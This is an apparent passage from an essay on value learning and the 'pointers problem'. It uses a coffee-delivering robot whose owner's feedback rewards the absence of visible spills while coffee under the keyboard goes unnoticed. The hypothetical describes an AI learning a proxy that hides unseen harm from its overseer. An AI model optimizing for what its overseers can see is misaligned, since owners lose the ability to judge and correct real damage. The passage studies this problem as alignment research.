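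The same problem can arise with ordinary objects. Suppose the robot shows its owner photographs of the desk after different deliveries and asks which result is best. The owner rejects every photograph with a visible puddle but doesn't notice that in another, coffee has run under the keyboard. The robot may learn that its owner minds visible spills, when the owner actually wants a working laptop. If the robot has no variable for damage inside the laptop, no setting of θ can represent that preference.

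If the robot instead used the owner's model of the world, it would adopt the owner's mistakes. The first commenter on *The Pointers Problem* replies that an AI should use the beliefs people would endorse on reflection, and should learn from people how to handle cases like the ghosts. An owner who trusts the robot's moisture sensor would want it to act on the reading, even if the keyboard looks dry. The commenter's aim seems reasonable, but the robot would then also have to infer what people would endorse on reflection, which is at least as hard to observe as what they prefer.

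Defenders of θ can reply that a mug robot only needs to know how its owner trades a few measurable things against each other, at this desk, for the next few weeks, and doesn't need a complete account of the owner's values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a version of this, since they think reward learning can suit narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trade-offs. In that role θ is an approximation, and a designer can test it by checking whether weights learned from last week's corrections predict this week's choices. The test would show whether the owner had changed their mind, and perhaps whether their answers depended on how the robot asked. It wouldn't reveal harm the owner hadn't noticed, such as coffee under the keyboard, until the laptop stopped working.
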